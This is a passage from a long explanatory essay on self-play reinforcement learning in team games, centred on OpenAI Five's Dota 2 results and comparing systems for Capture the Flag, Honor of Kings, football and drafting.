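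The larger uncertainty is whether $p$ would have stayed the same over a longer series. After the match, Sundstein said that OG would win at least one game out of five and would win "very very reliably" if it could play 50. OpenAI Five did not learn between games, whereas OG could have studied its habits. Sundstein thought it had exploitable flaws in how it played around vision, but a best-of-three is too short for a human team to find out whether such flaws are real.

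OG also had little experience of the restricted game. In a Reddit discussion started by the writer gwern, one commenter argued that professionals had no reason to practise with 17 heroes when their tournaments used all of them. The draft gives some support to this, since OG's first pick raised OpenAI Five's estimate of its own chance of winning from 52.8% to 65.1%, though that estimate is not an independent measure. Irpan added that OG, the champions of August 2018, ranked only about 11th on one list by April 2019. He did not think this mattered much, because the system had also beaten other professional teams and more training would probably have let it beat the rest.

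gwern raised a different problem. OG never pushed OpenAI Five hard enough to show whether it still fell apart when behind. Thousands of opponents with time to experiment would be a better test of that, and OpenAI provided one a few days later.

### The public Arena

From April 18 to 21, 2019, OpenAI let anyone play against the system online in an event called OpenAI Five Arena. OpenAI wanted to know whether creative or unusual play could beat it consistently. 3,193 teams played 7,257 games. OpenAI Five won 99.4% of them, losing 42 games to 29 teams.

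This figure counts as wins the 3,140 games in which the human team quit, sometimes immediately after a bad draft. Among finished games, OpenAI Five won 4,075 of 4,117, or 99.0%. Leaving out the abandoned games slightly understates its win rate, since most people who quit were probably losing, but counting them all as wins slightly overstates it, since some players left for technical or personal reasons. GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* mixed the two counts, reporting 4,075 wins with a 99.4% win rate.

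According to GamesBeat, the 115 players who beat OpenAI Five had an average matchmaking rating of 6,500. OpenAI put a rating of 5,000 at about the 95th percentile. GamesBeat also reports that these players' teams won only 24% of their games, so their 42 wins took about 175 games.

One team won ten games. The other 28 teams shared the remaining 32 wins, so at least 24 of them won exactly once.

WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* explains only in general terms how some human teams won. OpenAI had switched off learning, so every team met the same opponent and could repeat whatever had worked before. In the Reddit session, a player who had watched some of the human wins suggested that OpenAI Five reacted to what it could see without anticipating what was hidden. For example, it did not seem to suspect an ambush when enemies vanished from the map, as a human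 team would. An OpenAI researcher replied that it was hard to compare the network's play with human reasoning, and that training had taught it to counter the strategies that came up in self-play.

Several people who knew the system had similar suspicions. Sundstein mentioned vision. Before the match with paiN Gaming, PC Gamer's *How the OpenAI Five tore apart a team of Dota 2 pros* quoted the view that beating it mechanically was impossible, and that a team would have to use the fog, items and abilities in unexpected ways. One would expect this from self-play in a game with hidden information, because the network learned what enemies in the fog are likely to be doing from opponents who played like itself, and a human team may act differently. But nobody in these accounts analyzed the 42 losses, so this explanation remains a plausible guess.

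Greg Brockman told GamesBeat that no one had found an easy exploit of the kind that works against hand-programmed bots. The timing of the losses supports this. The first human win came after 459 games. Three teams had won after 1,000 games, and 26 more won in the remaining 6,257, so the rate rose only from about 3 to about 4 new winning teams per thousand games. It should have climbed steeply if someone had discovered a trick that ordinary teams could copy. By contrast, Irpan recalled that members of the public beat OpenAI's earlier one-against-one bot with a variety of tricks.

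Four days of human attempts are still a limited search, whereas the adversary that beat KataGo, the Go program discussed earlier, was trained specifically to beat it. The Arena shows that a large crowd could not quickly find and share a weakness in OpenAI Five, but one team's ten wins suggest that OpenAI Five had weaknesses a strong team could use repeatedly.

### What OpenAI left out or scripted

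OpenAI Five could play 17 of the 117 heroes. OpenAI also removed the Illusion Rune, a bonus that heroes can pick up on the map, and three items: Helm of the Dominator, Manta Style and Necronomicon. All four let one player control several units at once, and OpenAI wanted to avoid the engineering work of supporting that.

OpenAI first chose heroes that it expected the network to learn easily, such as those with simple abilities who attack from a distance, and later added others for balance. One commenter in gwern's discussion argued that this selection happened to protect OpenAI Five's style of play. Teams usually counter opponents who move around as a group by sending fast heroes around them to destroy undefended buildings, and the pool had no heroes who are good at this. Another critic, in the Reddit session with OpenAI, calculated that 17 heroes make 6,188 possible teams of five, or 0.0037%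 of the 167,549,733 possible with the full set.

That percentage exaggerates the gap, because a team with one unfamiliar hero is not an entirely new problem. OpenAI's defenders also fairly pointed out that two years earlier its bot had played one hero against one opponent, and people had doubted that the method would go further. But expanding the hero pool was harder than OpenAI expected, and an attempt with 25 heroes did not reach professional level in time for the match with OG.

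Some decisions that human players make never reached the network. OpenAI wrote rules for them instead:

| Decision | OpenAI's rule |
|---|---|
| Which ability to improve at each level | A fixed order for each hero |
| Which lasting items to buy | A fixed order for each hero |
| Which consumable items to buy, such as healing | Keep a set stock, and stop buying after a certain time |
| Which items to carry ready for use | Roughly, the most valuable ones |
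| Where the courier goes | A simple program |

These rules were partly left over from the start of the project, when the network controlled only a few actions. OpenAI gave it control of more over time. After the defeats at The International, OpenAI listed the remaining scripts as something to remove. OpenAI Five beat OG with most of them still in place. Berner and colleagues believe the network would have played better without them, but saw no need to keep removing them once it was beating the best human players.

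In the Reddit session, members of the team described two late changes that OpenAI tried and then reversed. The first let the network, rather than a script, choose which items to keep ready. The network learned to do this about as well as the script, but training became unstable in the weeks before the match with OG, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version that still used the script. The second change added the tango, a cheap item that heals a hero who eats a tree. OpenAI had left tangos out because the network originally received no information about most trees, and OpenAI removed them again about a week before the match.

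The scripts helped OpenAI Five by sparing it difficult decisions, but they made some of those decisions badly, which affected how the network played. Viewers noticed that OpenAI Five sometimes placed four wards on the same spot, which wastes three of them. The script had bought the wards, which a human player would not have done, and OpenAI's theory was that the heroes were dumping them to make room for better items.

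### How much of its skill came from self-play?

Berner and colleagues write that OpenAI Five trained "without any human gameplay data", but they note an exception in a footnote. During training, OpenAI randomly deleted items from each hero's shopping list and inserted others, so that the network would learn to face opponents with different equipment. The probability of inserting an item depended on how often human players buy it for that hero.

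This exception is small. It gave the network a more realistic variety of equipment to play with and against, but the network never saw a human game or learned to copy human moves. People contributed more through design. The reward list was based on what experienced players consider good, such as gold and towers. OpenAI Five's standard shopping lists were, in the paper's words, "carefully crafted", and the acknowledgments thank a Dota 2 expert for guides and builds. OpenAI also compared the win rates of different lists before choosing one.

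OpenAI also adjusted the training games to teach specific behaviors. Early versions of the network always lost to Roshan, a powerful monster, and learned to avoid it. They would have kept doing so even after they became strong enough to win. OpenAI therefore set Roshan's health randomly between zero and its full value in each training game, so that even a weak team sometimes killed it and collected the reward.

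"Purely by self-play" therefore accurately describes where the network's examples of play came from, but it is misleading if it suggests that the system started with only the rules and worked out everything else. The small run that rewarded only wins, described earlier, comes closest to learning from the rules alone, but it kept the settings of the normal small runs apart from its longer horizon, and it stopped far below professional level.

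AlphaStar had a similar difficulty in StarCraft II, where players must decide which buildings and units to produce and in what order. Its developers guided those choices with statistics from human replays. OpenAI wrote fixed lists for the equivalent choice in Dota 2, which items to buy. These long-term choices have delayed effects, so reinforcement learning has difficulty determining how much each one contributed to the result.

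### Was the contest fair?

OpenAI Five received the state of the game as numbers through Valve's bot interface instead of looking at a screen. For every visible unit, the numbers included its attack damage, its health at each of the last 16 decisions and the time until its next projectile would arrive, all of which human players have to look up or estimate. GamesBeat called this design "somewhat controversial".

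OpenAI Five received the state of the game as data instead of images. Berner and colleagues chose this because of the computation needed to draw every frame and because they wanted to study strategy, not vision. They took care to give the network only information that a human player could also get, and they left out some small things that humans can see. They did not think the difference had biased the comparison with human players much.

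OpenAI's argument considers only what information is available to a player, not whether the player notices it. If an enemy hero crosses a gap in the fog for half a second while a human is looking at a fight elsewhere, the human may miss it. All five copies of the network always received that information, which is a real advantage in a game with hidden information. Nobody measured how large the advantage was, but OpenAI could have estimated it by limiting each copy to the part of the map that fits on a screen.

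**Reaction time.** The dispute over speed is easier to settle with numbers. OpenAI Five received information every four frames. A surprise could fall on any of those frames, and the earliest response came 5 to 8 frames later, or 167 to 267 milliseconds. The average was

$$\frac{5+6+7+8}{4} = 6.5 \text{ frames} \approx 217 \text{ ms}$$

The June 2018 version was much faster, averaging 82.5 milliseconds, or 2.5 frames, according to Brockman in The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* (2018). The four-frame difference matches the one-decision delay in the final system described earlier. Irpan, who did not know about this delay when watching the match with OG, thought the system no longer looked superhuman, but like a player with very good mechanics.

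Berner and colleagues compared OpenAI Five's reaction time of 217 milliseconds with a typical human reaction time of 250. The human figure comes from a study of first-year medical students, and they acknowledge that reliable data on Dota 2 professionals are hard to find. They also expect people to react more slowly in a real game than in a laboratory, where people only wait for a signal.

OpenAI Five's reaction times were more consistent than a human's, which a comparison of averages doesn't show. One critic in the Reddit session described a common situation in which an enemy hero, Lion, suddenly appears and begins a stunning spell that takes 300 milliseconds to cast. The target can block it by activating an item in time. OpenAI Five's slowest reaction was 267 milliseconds, so it could respond every time. A human who averages 250 milliseconds when fully alert will sometimes take longer than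 300. The same critic objected to the system's exact calculation of whether a combination of spells would kill a target. Another user replied that neither objection mattered, because OpenAI was building a research system and not a fair opponent.

That reply is right about the project's purpose, but it doesn't support the claim that the system outplayed human champions, which depends on how it won. Dotabuff's analysis of the match attributed the win mostly to correct split-second decisions, such as which enemy to attack together and how long a hero could survive in a fight. If that analysis is right, part of the victory came from precision that no human team could match, whatever its strategy.

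The August 2018 games are evidence on the other side. The system already had the same kind of data feed, and nothing in Berner and colleagues' later figures suggests that its reactions were slower, yet it lost to three strong teams. Those advantages were therefore not enough to beat professionals, and something else must have improved between August and April. Some of the improvement was probably still in execution, since the network could also have become better at fighting. But the system went from losing every long game to winning two that lasted 48 minutes or more, which suggests that its longer-term decisions had improved too.

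### Since 2019

OpenAI retired OpenAI Five as a competitor after the match with OG. The company had tried and failed to reach professional level with more heroes, and its researchers said in the Reddit session that there was not much more to gain from competition. They preferred to use Dota 2 for studying learning algorithms and had no plan to keep the system available to the public. One game needed only 32 processor cores, but the network would have fallen further behind with every update from Valve unless OpenAI kept training it.

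OpenAI Five never played unrestricted Dota 2, and no later system appears to have done so at professional level, so whether the method could handle the full game remains untested. Critics who called the result a "hollow victory" expected that it could not. gwern answered that people had been just as sure the method would never get from one-against-one to five-against-five.

The closest thing to a new challenge came on November 25, 2025, when Elon Musk proposed that Grok 5, the next model from his company xAI, play the best human League of Legends team in 2026. League of Legends, made by Riot Games, is similar to Dota 2 in that two teams of five fight across three lanes under fog of war. The conditions reported by Sheep Esports (2025) addressed the main complaints about OpenAI Five. Grok would see the game only through a camera pointed at a monitor, with vision no sharper than a person's,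 and would react and click no faster than a human.

T1, the South Korean team that had just won its third world championship in a row, accepted Musk's challenge the same day. Marc Merrill, a co-founder of Riot, replied, "Let's Discuss :)". Musk had said that Grok 5 was designed to play any game by reading the instructions and experimenting, according to PCGamesN's *Elon Musk wants Grok AI to challenge League of Legends' best esports*, a very different method from OpenAI Five's 45,000 years of self-play. A win for Grok would have shown that a general model can learn a team game quickly under human limits, but it would have been little evidence of whether self-play could do the same.

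Financial News' *Faker, Let's Compete* (2025) reported that xAI expected to launch Grok 5 in the first quarter of 2026. In April, IBTimes Australia's *Elon Musk's Grok AI vs Faker* (2026) still gave no exact date for the match, and no report of one had appeared by early December. T1 is also no longer the reigning champion, as Gen.G and Bilibili Gaming played the 2026 Worlds final (정, 2026, *젠지와 BLG, 15일 오전 4시 월즈 결승 격돌…이기는 팀이 창단 첫 우승*). T1's next exhibition, on December 5, was against three European teams of human players (정, 2026, *T1, 레드불 리그서 유럽 3팀 연달아 상대…레클레스는 Karmine Corp와 만날 수도*).

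## Does the method work in other team games, and at what cost?

OpenAI Five is one system in one game, so its results cannot show how much of its success depended on Dota 2 or on OpenAI's computing budget. Other groups have used self-play or similar methods to train agents in a first-person shooter, a game similar to Dota 2, and football. Costs have also fallen. One 2026 project produced a winning policy for a small Dota-like game for a few hundred dollars, though it won from only one side of the map and showed little teamwork.

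### Capture the Flag from pixels

DeepMind used a modified version of Quake III Arena, a first-person shooter from 1999. In its Capture the Flag mode, players try to carry the other team's flag back to their own base, and can score only while their own flag is there. A tagged player drops any flag they are carrying and returns to their own base. The team with more captures after five minutes wins.

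*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) describes agents that had much less information than OpenAI Five's heroes. Each received only an 84-by-84-pixel image of its own first-person view and the points it earned. It could not see what its teammate saw or send messages. A program generated a new map for every game, so memorizing a route was useless.

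DeepMind trained a population of 30 agents together, each with its own network, in two-against-two games. For each game, the system chose teammates and opponents of similar skill from this population. An agent therefore had to work with teammates whose parameters differed from its own, whereas OpenAI Five's teammates were all copies of one network.

Each agent's rewards also evolved during training. Quake awards points for 13 kinds of events, such as picking up a flag, and each agent had its own table of rewards for these events. From time to time, the system compared two agents. If one was clearly weaker, it received a copy of the stronger agent's network, reward table and learning settings, and the system then changed some of these values at random by 20%. Reward tables that led to wins spread through the population. The reward for picking up the enemy flag was large early on and later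 shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for conceding a capture doubled.

In Capture the Flag, an agent trained by plain self-play and rewarded only for winning learned nothing, although a game has only 4,500 steps. OpenAI's small win-only run did learn in much longer games, but it used far more computation and a different algorithm. With Quake's standard points as rewards, plain self-play learned but leveled off below strong human players. That baseline also lacked the final agents' more elaborate memory, so evolving rewards cannot explain the whole gap between it and them.

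Forty people with experience of first-person games then played in randomly mixed teams of humans and agents, without knowing which was which. A pair of agents captured an average of 16 more flags per game than a pair of humans. Humans beat a pair of agents only when they had an agent as a teammate, and even then their probability of winning was only 5%. The organizers did not let the players talk to each other, which probably hurt the human pairs most.

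In a second test without that handicap, two professional games testers, who were free to talk, played against a fixed pair of agents. On one complicated map that never changed, the testers were winning consistently after six hours. They had studied and mapped the agents' preferred routes and timed their own runs to avoid them. When the map changed every game, they won 25% of games, even after twelve hours of practice.

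I think this is the most useful result for judging OpenAI Five. The agents had habits that people could learn and exploit, and changing maps hid those habits without removing them. Dota 2 is always played on the same map, so the result gives some support to Sundstein's belief that OG would have won games in a long series.

The agents also had faster reactions and better aim. On average, they tried to tag a newly visible opponent after 258 milliseconds and hit 80% of the time, while humans took 559 milliseconds and hit 48% of the time. When Jaderberg and colleagues lowered the agents' accuracy to human level, they still beat scripted bots more often than humans did. Slowing the agents' successful tags to 375 milliseconds made no difference, but at 448 milliseconds their win rate fell to 85%. Humans' successful tags took 627 milliseconds, so these figures do not show how the agents would do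 at human speed.

### Honor of Kings, one against one

Honor of Kings, a mobile game by Tencent, has the same basic design as Dota 2, with heroes, lanes, towers and enemies that a player cannot always see. Tencent began with the one-against-one mode, which requires control of a single hero but no teamwork. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a separate network for each hero. Each network played against itself, with rewards modeled on OpenAI's.

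Their system learned from data that many older versions of the network had generated, which exposes a gap in PPO. Suppose an old version chose an action with probability 1%, the current one would choose it with probability 50%, and the action turned out badly, with an advantage of −1. The ratio $w_t$ is 50, so this one sample enters the objective as −50 and can swamp the rest of the batch. PPO's clip does not help, because it takes the smaller of two values and −50 is the smaller one. Ye and colleagues added a floor for actions with a negative advantage:

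$$\max\Big(\min\big(w_t \hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(w_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big),\ c\,\hat{A}_t\Big), \qquad c = 3$$

The sample now counts as −3. Since the floor does not depend on the current network, the sample produces no gradient. This makes training more stable, but the network learns nothing from the sample.

Training one hero took 48 GPUs and 18,000 processor cores. Ye and colleagues tracked one hero's progress. Its network beat the game's built-in AI after about 6 hours, reached the top 1% of players after about 30, and was comparable to professionals after about 70.

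Five professionals then each played a best-of-five match against the system with the hero they specialized in. Four lost 3–0 and one lost 3–1. At a games fair in Shanghai in August 2019, the system won 2,096 of 2,100 games against ranked members of the public, who could win a $600 phone.

### Honor of Kings, five against five

The team game raised the problem that had stopped OpenAI at 17 heroes. The number of ways to pick ten different heroes and divide them into two teams grows very fast with the size of the pool:

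$$\binom{17}{10}\binom{10}{5} = 4{,}900{,}896, \qquad \binom{40}{10}\binom{10}{5} = 213{,}610{,}453{,}056$$

OpenAI drew the heroes for each training game at random. With a pool of 17 heroes, each hero appears in 59% of games, but with 40 it appears in only 25%. The network has to learn to play each hero while its teammates keep changing.

In *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Tencent separated these two problems. It divided 40 heroes into four groups of ten and split each group into two fixed teams of five, using records of human games to choose teams that would each win about half the time. It then trained a separate network, called a teacher, on each of the four matchups by self-play.

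The next stage, distillation, merged the teachers into one larger network, called the student. The student played the same fixed matchups while training pushed its outputs toward those of the teacher for that matchup. It minimized

$$\sum_i \mathbb{E}\Big[\, H^{\times}(\pi_i \,\|\, \pi_\theta) + \sum_k \big(\hat V_i^k - \hat V_\theta^k\big)^2 \Big]$$

where $\pi_i$ is the policy of teacher $i$ and $\pi_\theta$ that of the student. The first term, the cross-entropy, is smallest when the student gives every action the same probability as the teacher. The second compares their value estimates, which Tencent split into five parts, such as one for gold and experience and one for damaging buildings. Since the student chose the actions, it got the teacher's advice on the situations that its own play led to, mistakes included.

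Tencent switched to random line-ups from the whole pool only after this, whereas OpenAI had used them from the start. The student could already play every hero, so this last stage mainly had to teach it new combinations. The table shows the training time with 320 GPUs and 35,000 processor cores.

| Heroes | Training | Fixed line-ups | Distillation | Random line-ups | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
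| 20 | Random from the start | | | 192 hours | 192 hours |
| 20 | Staged | 72 hours | 48 hours | 24 hours | 144 hours |
| 40 | Random from the start | | | over 480 hours | did not converge |
| 40 | Staged | 144 hours | 48 hours | 144 hours | 336 hours |

Training in stages saved a quarter of the time with 20 heroes, and with 40 it succeeded where training on random line-ups failed. After 480 hours, the network trained on random line-ups was 400 Elo points below the professional-level network that Tencent used as a yardstick, which on the usual scale means winning about one game in eleven against it. This is good evidence for the staged method within Tencent's system and budget, but random line-ups might still work with 40 heroes given longer training. Tencent stopped this run after 20 days, while OpenAI Five trained for 180.

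Staged training also used less compute than OpenAI's Rerun, about 108,000 GPU-hours compared with about 1.35 million (1,024 GPUs for 55 days). The GPUs and the games differ, so the ratio of about 12 is only a rough guide. Part of the reduction came from a smaller network, with 17 million parameters instead of 159 million.

During training, Tencent also gave the value function information about enemies hidden from the policy, an idea that Berner and colleagues had recommended but not tested for Dota 2. This raised the agent's rating, as did splitting the value estimate into five parts.

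From February to April 2020, professional teams played the 40-hero system every week, and Tencent encouraged them to use their best heroes and try different strategies. The system won 40 of 42 matches, giving a 95% confidence interval of 84% to 99% for its win rate. An earlier version with 20 heroes had won all 30 of its matches. The pool was limited to 40 of the game's 101 heroes, but players could buy any item, and Tencent's paper reports no other restrictions once a match began. The system drafted its own heroes with a search method, which the next section describes.

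In May 2020 Tencent opened the system to the public for five days, but only to players near the game's highest rank. It won 627,280 of 642,047 matches, or 97.7%. OpenAI Five won 99.4% of its Arena matches, but anyone could play in those. An overall win rate also doesn't show whether some of the 14,767 losses came from a trick players had learned to repeat.

Speed was less of an issue here than in Dota 2. The system responded after 193 milliseconds and made 80.5 actions a minute, against 80.3 for top players. Its opening moves differed from those of human teams, which usually send particular types of heroes to particular lanes. One professional coach called how it divided resources "a bit weird but effective", and said that copying some of it had slightly raised the team's gold and experience in parts of the game.

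### Football and the shortage of goals

Google Research Football is a simulated football game that researchers use to test teamwork. Unlike Dota 2, it has almost no hidden state, because each player observes the ball, its teammates and its opponents. A player still does not know what the other 21 will do next.

The reward makes learning difficult. A full match lasts 3,000 steps, and the natural reward is +1 for scoring a goal and −1 for conceding one. Players who act at random rarely score, so for a long time they have nothing to learn from. When they do score, ten players share the credit, though most of them did not have the ball. Luck adds noise, since the same shot from the same position can score or miss.

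One remedy is to reward progress up the field. *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, gives an attacker a reward of 0.1 the first time it has the ball in each of ten zones in the opponent's half, for a total of 1, the same as for a goal. Another is to train on short drills that start near the goal, such as three attackers against one defender and a goalkeeper. Most research on the game has used these drills, and *Episodic Memory Temporal Consistency for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses them and rewards only goals.

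In *TiZero*, Lin, Huang and colleagues (2023) trained agents to play the full eleven-a-side game through ten levels of difficulty. At the lowest level, the players and the ball start close to the opponent's goal, and the opponents are slow and tire easily, so even untrained agents score. Once the agents do well enough, they move up a level and play against a copy of themselves from the level below. Straka and colleagues used the same technique in Generals.io.

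After the tenth level, the agents alternated between two kinds of training games. In one, they played the latest saved version 80% of the time and older versions 20% of the time, the same split as OpenAI Five. In the other, they played opponents drawn from all past versions based on each version's strength.

Lin and colleagues also changed how PPO limits updates for a team. MAPPO, the team version of PPO described earlier, clips each player's probability ratio separately. If ten players each raise the probability of their action by 20%, all of them stay within the limit, but the probability of the team's joint action grows by a factor of

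$$1.2^{10} \approx 6.2$$

TiZero instead multiplies the ten ratios together and clips the product. With a limit of 20% for the whole team, if all ten players change equally, each can raise the probability of its action by only about 1.8%. The limit therefore applies to the team's joint action, which determines the shared reward. Lin and colleagues report better results and lower memory use than with MAPPO.

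In published tests, TiZero played only against other programs. It beat all earlier systems, raising win rates by more than 30%, and ranked first on a public evaluation platform in October 2022. One of those earlier systems, WeKick, had won a 2020 competition with over 1,000 teams. WeKick had an easier task because it controlled one player at a time and left the others to the game's own AI.

TiZero learned without human or machine demonstrations, but Lin and colleagues' claim that it learned "from scratch" needs the same qualification as OpenAI Five's "purely by self-play". According to *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), people supplied the sequence of levels, extra rewards, additional inputs and a filter that blocks illegal actions. Fixed rules also controlled the goalkeeper. Training took about 40 days on hundreds of processors.

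### A ten-hero game for a few hundred dollars

PufferLib, an open-source library for reinforcement learning, includes a simplified game in the style of Dota 2. Two teams of five heroes fight over three lanes with 22 towers, and each hero has a different role, such as healer or tank. The game comes with a trained policy, a single small network that controls all five heroes on a side. Each hero receives only 510 bytes of information, arranged around its position.

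Kieto (2026), in *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, trained a new policy for this game entirely inside a learned simulator. The simulator was a neural network with 660,000 parameters, trained on recordings of real matches to predict how the game unfolds. The new policy always played against the policy supplied with the game, so this was not self-play. Cloud computing for the project cost $382, plus $214 on the same account that Kieto could not attribute and about $100 from before the billing records began.

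The policy won 421 of 600 real games (70.2%) as the Radiant, the team on one side of the map, but won none as the Dire, the team on the other side.

When the supplied policy played against itself, the Radiant side won all 300 games, so the game strongly favors the Radiant for these players. Kieto's policy therefore did worse than the supplied one as the Radiant, and it took more than twice as long to win. It also played badly as the Dire, losing in about 1,290 steps, whereas the supplied policy lasted 2,270.

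It won with little teamwork:

| Playing as the Radiant | Kieto's policy | Supplied policy |
|---|---|---|
| Time with at least three heroes close together | 9% | 54% |
| Enemy deaths that followed a stun | 7% | 26% |
| Allies reached by each healing spell | 0.13 | 0.83 |
| Enemy towers destroyed per game | 10.0 | 6.2 |
| Kills and deaths per game | 9 and 31 | 36 and 30 |

The simulator is a likely reason for the lack of teamwork. Towers fell at about the right rate in it, but it produced only 17% of the real number of stuns, and heroes died 2.4 times as often in real games as in the simulator. A policy is unlikely to learn to set up kills with stuns if stuns are rare in training. Kieto presents this explanation as an inference. The policy already played this way before the simulator improved, and the decisive experiment, fixing the stuns and seeing whether teamwork appears, has not been done.

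Simulated practice also taught the policy to exploit the simulator's errors. For example, it avoided fights because the simulator rewarded safe play too much. Its real win rate collapsed within a few updates, but its results inside the simulator did not reveal the decline. Kieto prevented this by retraining the simulator on the policy's newest real games, removing the penalty for dying, and penalizing the policy for drifting too far from the version that had won the most real games. The project played about 46,000 real games, most of them to compare versions. The method therefore could not simply replace a game that runs slowly, such as Dota 2.

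### Vision-language models as players

A vision-language model takes images and text as input. It has learned a good deal about the world before it starts practicing a game, so it could in principle learn a team game with far less practice than self-play needs. Musk's proposed match for Grok 5 was based on this idea.

In *MOBA-VL*, Zhong, Zhao and colleagues (2026) present a 9-billion-parameter model built mainly to commentate on matches. To make it play Honor of Kings, they connected it to NitroGen, an Nvidia model that turns game images into controller actions. NitroGen acts at every step, while the slower commentary model updates its guidance every six steps. The combined system learned by imitating more than 2,000 minutes of human play, all with one hero, and never trained against itself.

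Zhong and colleagues let it play against the game's built-in bots and had GPT-6 Astra grade a video of the first 130 seconds of each match. It averaged 45.5 out of 100 over six criteria, such as movement and buying equipment, while NitroGen alone averaged 37.2. The two scored nearly the same on supporting teammates, at 52 and 50. The grades don't measure who would have won, and the opponents were far weaker than the professionals whom Tencent's system beat in 2020. The test also used a small model and little data, so it is poor evidence about what the largest models of late 2026 could do.

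### What carried over and what did not

The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes reusing a training method in a new game from reusing a trained policy there. The self-play systems reused the method, but each group trained a new network for its own game.

The method transferred well to other team games. OpenAI Five, Tencent's system and TiZero all used versions of PPO, a network with an LSTM memory, and one set of parameters for all teammates. Tencent kept several of OpenAI's settings, including $\epsilon = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.95$. The Capture the Flag agents used a different learning algorithm and separate networks, so neither PPO nor shared parameters are essential. Tencent's system and TiZero also combine centralized training with decentralized execution, like most of the systems Li and colleagues reviewed.

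What each game needed anew was mostly a way to get learning started and to keep it varied:

| | OpenAI Five | Capture the Flag | Honor of Kings, five a side | Football |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent's input | Numbers for all that its team sees | Pixels from its own viewpoint | Numbers and a small local map | Numbers for the ball and all players |
| Early rewards | Hand-written list | Game points with evolving weights | Hand-written list in five groups | Extra rewards and starts near the goal |
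| Source of variety | Random teams from 17 heroes, past versions | 30 different agents, new maps | Fixed teams first, then random teams from 40 heroes | Ten levels, then a pool of past versions |
| Training | 180 days, up to 1,536 learning GPUs | 450,000 games | 14 days, 320 GPUs | About 40 days, hundreds of processors |

People designed almost every entry in the first three rows using knowledge of the particular game. Evolving the rewards automated part of that work for Capture the Flag, but Quake's designers had already decided which events earn points.

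Trained skill did carry over within a game. DeepMind's agents played on maps they had never seen and in teams of other sizes, and Tencent used distillation to transfer what four networks had learned into one. This kind of reuse is more useful than transfer between games to a company that wants to extend a system to more heroes or a new patch, and OpenAI used surgery for the same purpose.

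## Can an agent learn to draft from the full set of heroes?

A system that plays more heroes also has to choose among them before each game. The choice matters because a hero's strength depends on the other nine heroes in the game. *Which Heroes to Pick?* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of Anti-Mage, who drains his opponents' mana, the resource used to cast spells. He is a good pick against Medusa, who needs her mana to survive. OpenAI Five drafted from 17 heroes with a simple method that does not extend to the full set.

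### The draft in professional play

Official Dota 2 matches use Captains Mode, in which the teams alternate between banning and picking heroes. Neither team can use a banned hero. According to esports.gg's *A new approach to Captains Mode draft order in patch 7.34*, each team makes one pick, then three, then one, with bans before each round of picks.

| Stage | Team that picks first | Team that picks second |
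|---|---|---|
| First bans | 3 | 4 |
| First picks | 1 | 1 |
| Second bans | 2 | 1 |
| Second picks | 3 | 3 |
| Third bans | 2 | 2 |
| Last picks | 1 | 1 |

Patch 7.40 kept these numbers but changed the order of the first and third bans. Hawk Live's *Valve have finally impacted the Dota 2 pro scene* reports that the change arrived mid-tournament and that some people expected chaos.

Dota 2 had 127 heroes in August 2026, during its world championship, The International, and at least 128 by the November patch. Teams picked or banned 105 of the 127 in the championship's first 109 games, according to GosuGamers' *The International 2026 Group Stage meta overview* (2026). They banned Treant Protector in 101 of those games and picked him in the other eight, winning seven. Teams picked or banned him in all 148 games of the event, according to rdy.gg's *Why Treant Protector was the most contested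 hero at The International 2026* (2026).

### OpenAI Five's table of line-ups

OpenAI Five's training never rewarded it for choosing heroes well, because OpenAI drew the line-ups at random. But in June 2018 OpenAI had added an output that estimated the chance of winning, to inspect the network's predictions. At the start, games differ mainly in which heroes are on each side, so the estimate at that moment measures how good the match-up is.

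OpenAI trained this output much like the decoders described earlier. The target in a game's last segment was 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and the target in each earlier segment was the network's own estimate at the end of that segment.

OpenAI said the first drafting program took a week to build. For each of the 11 million match-ups possible with 18 heroes, the team made a fake opening frame and recorded the network's estimate. The later pool of 17 heroes allowed 4,900,896 match-ups.

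The program then worked backward through the draft, a method called minimax. Let $s$ be the heroes picked so far and $V(s)$ the chance of winning if both sides draft as well as possible from there. For a complete draft, $V$ is the number in the table. Before that,

$$V(s) = \begin{cases} \max_h V(s + h) & \text{if OpenAI Five picks next} \\ \min_h V(s + h) & \text{if the opponents pick next} \end{cases}$$

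where $h$ ranges over the heroes still available.

Suppose heroes A, B and C remain, OpenAI Five has one pick left, and the opponents pick last. The table shows made-up probabilities that OpenAI Five wins.

| OpenAI Five picks | Opponents reply with A | with B | with C | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 66% | 48% | 48% |
| B | 60% | | 50% | 50% |
| C | 54% | 56% | | 54% |

Hero A has the best average chance of winning, 57%, but the opponents would answer with C and cut it to 48%. Minimax picks C, which guarantees at least 54%.

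$V$ already assumes that the opponent will make the best possible pick, so it stays the same if they do and rises if they do not. In the first game against OG, it began at 52.8% and rose to 65.1% after OG's first pick. Berner and colleagues report that OG's second and third picks raised it further, while the last two left it unchanged.

By the same estimates, the order of picking hardly mattered. Radiant, the side OpenAI Five played in that game, had a 54% chance of winning if it picked first and 53% if it picked second. OG's choice of first hero lowered its estimated chance by about twelve percentage points.

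These percentages describe games in which OpenAI Five plays both sides, so they are a poor guide to how well OG drafted. The network had trouble with the geometry of Earthshaker's wall of rock and therefore placed a low value on him. A human who uses that ability well would get more out of Earthshaker than his value in the table. The program rated Riki, OG's fourth pick, as a best reply, although OpenAI Five and human players use him very differently. The same problem affects the August 2018 games against the commentators' team. After the first draft, OpenAI Five's estimated chance of winning was 95%, while people watching thought the line-ups were about even. OpenAI Five won that game, but it might also have won with an ordinary draft.

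### Why the table does not scale

The last section's formula for counting match-ups gives these totals for pools of different sizes.

| Game | Heroes | Match-ups |
|---|---|---|
| Dota 2, as OpenAI Five played OG | 17 | 4.9 million |
| Honor of Kings, Tencent's 2020 system | 40 | 214 billion |
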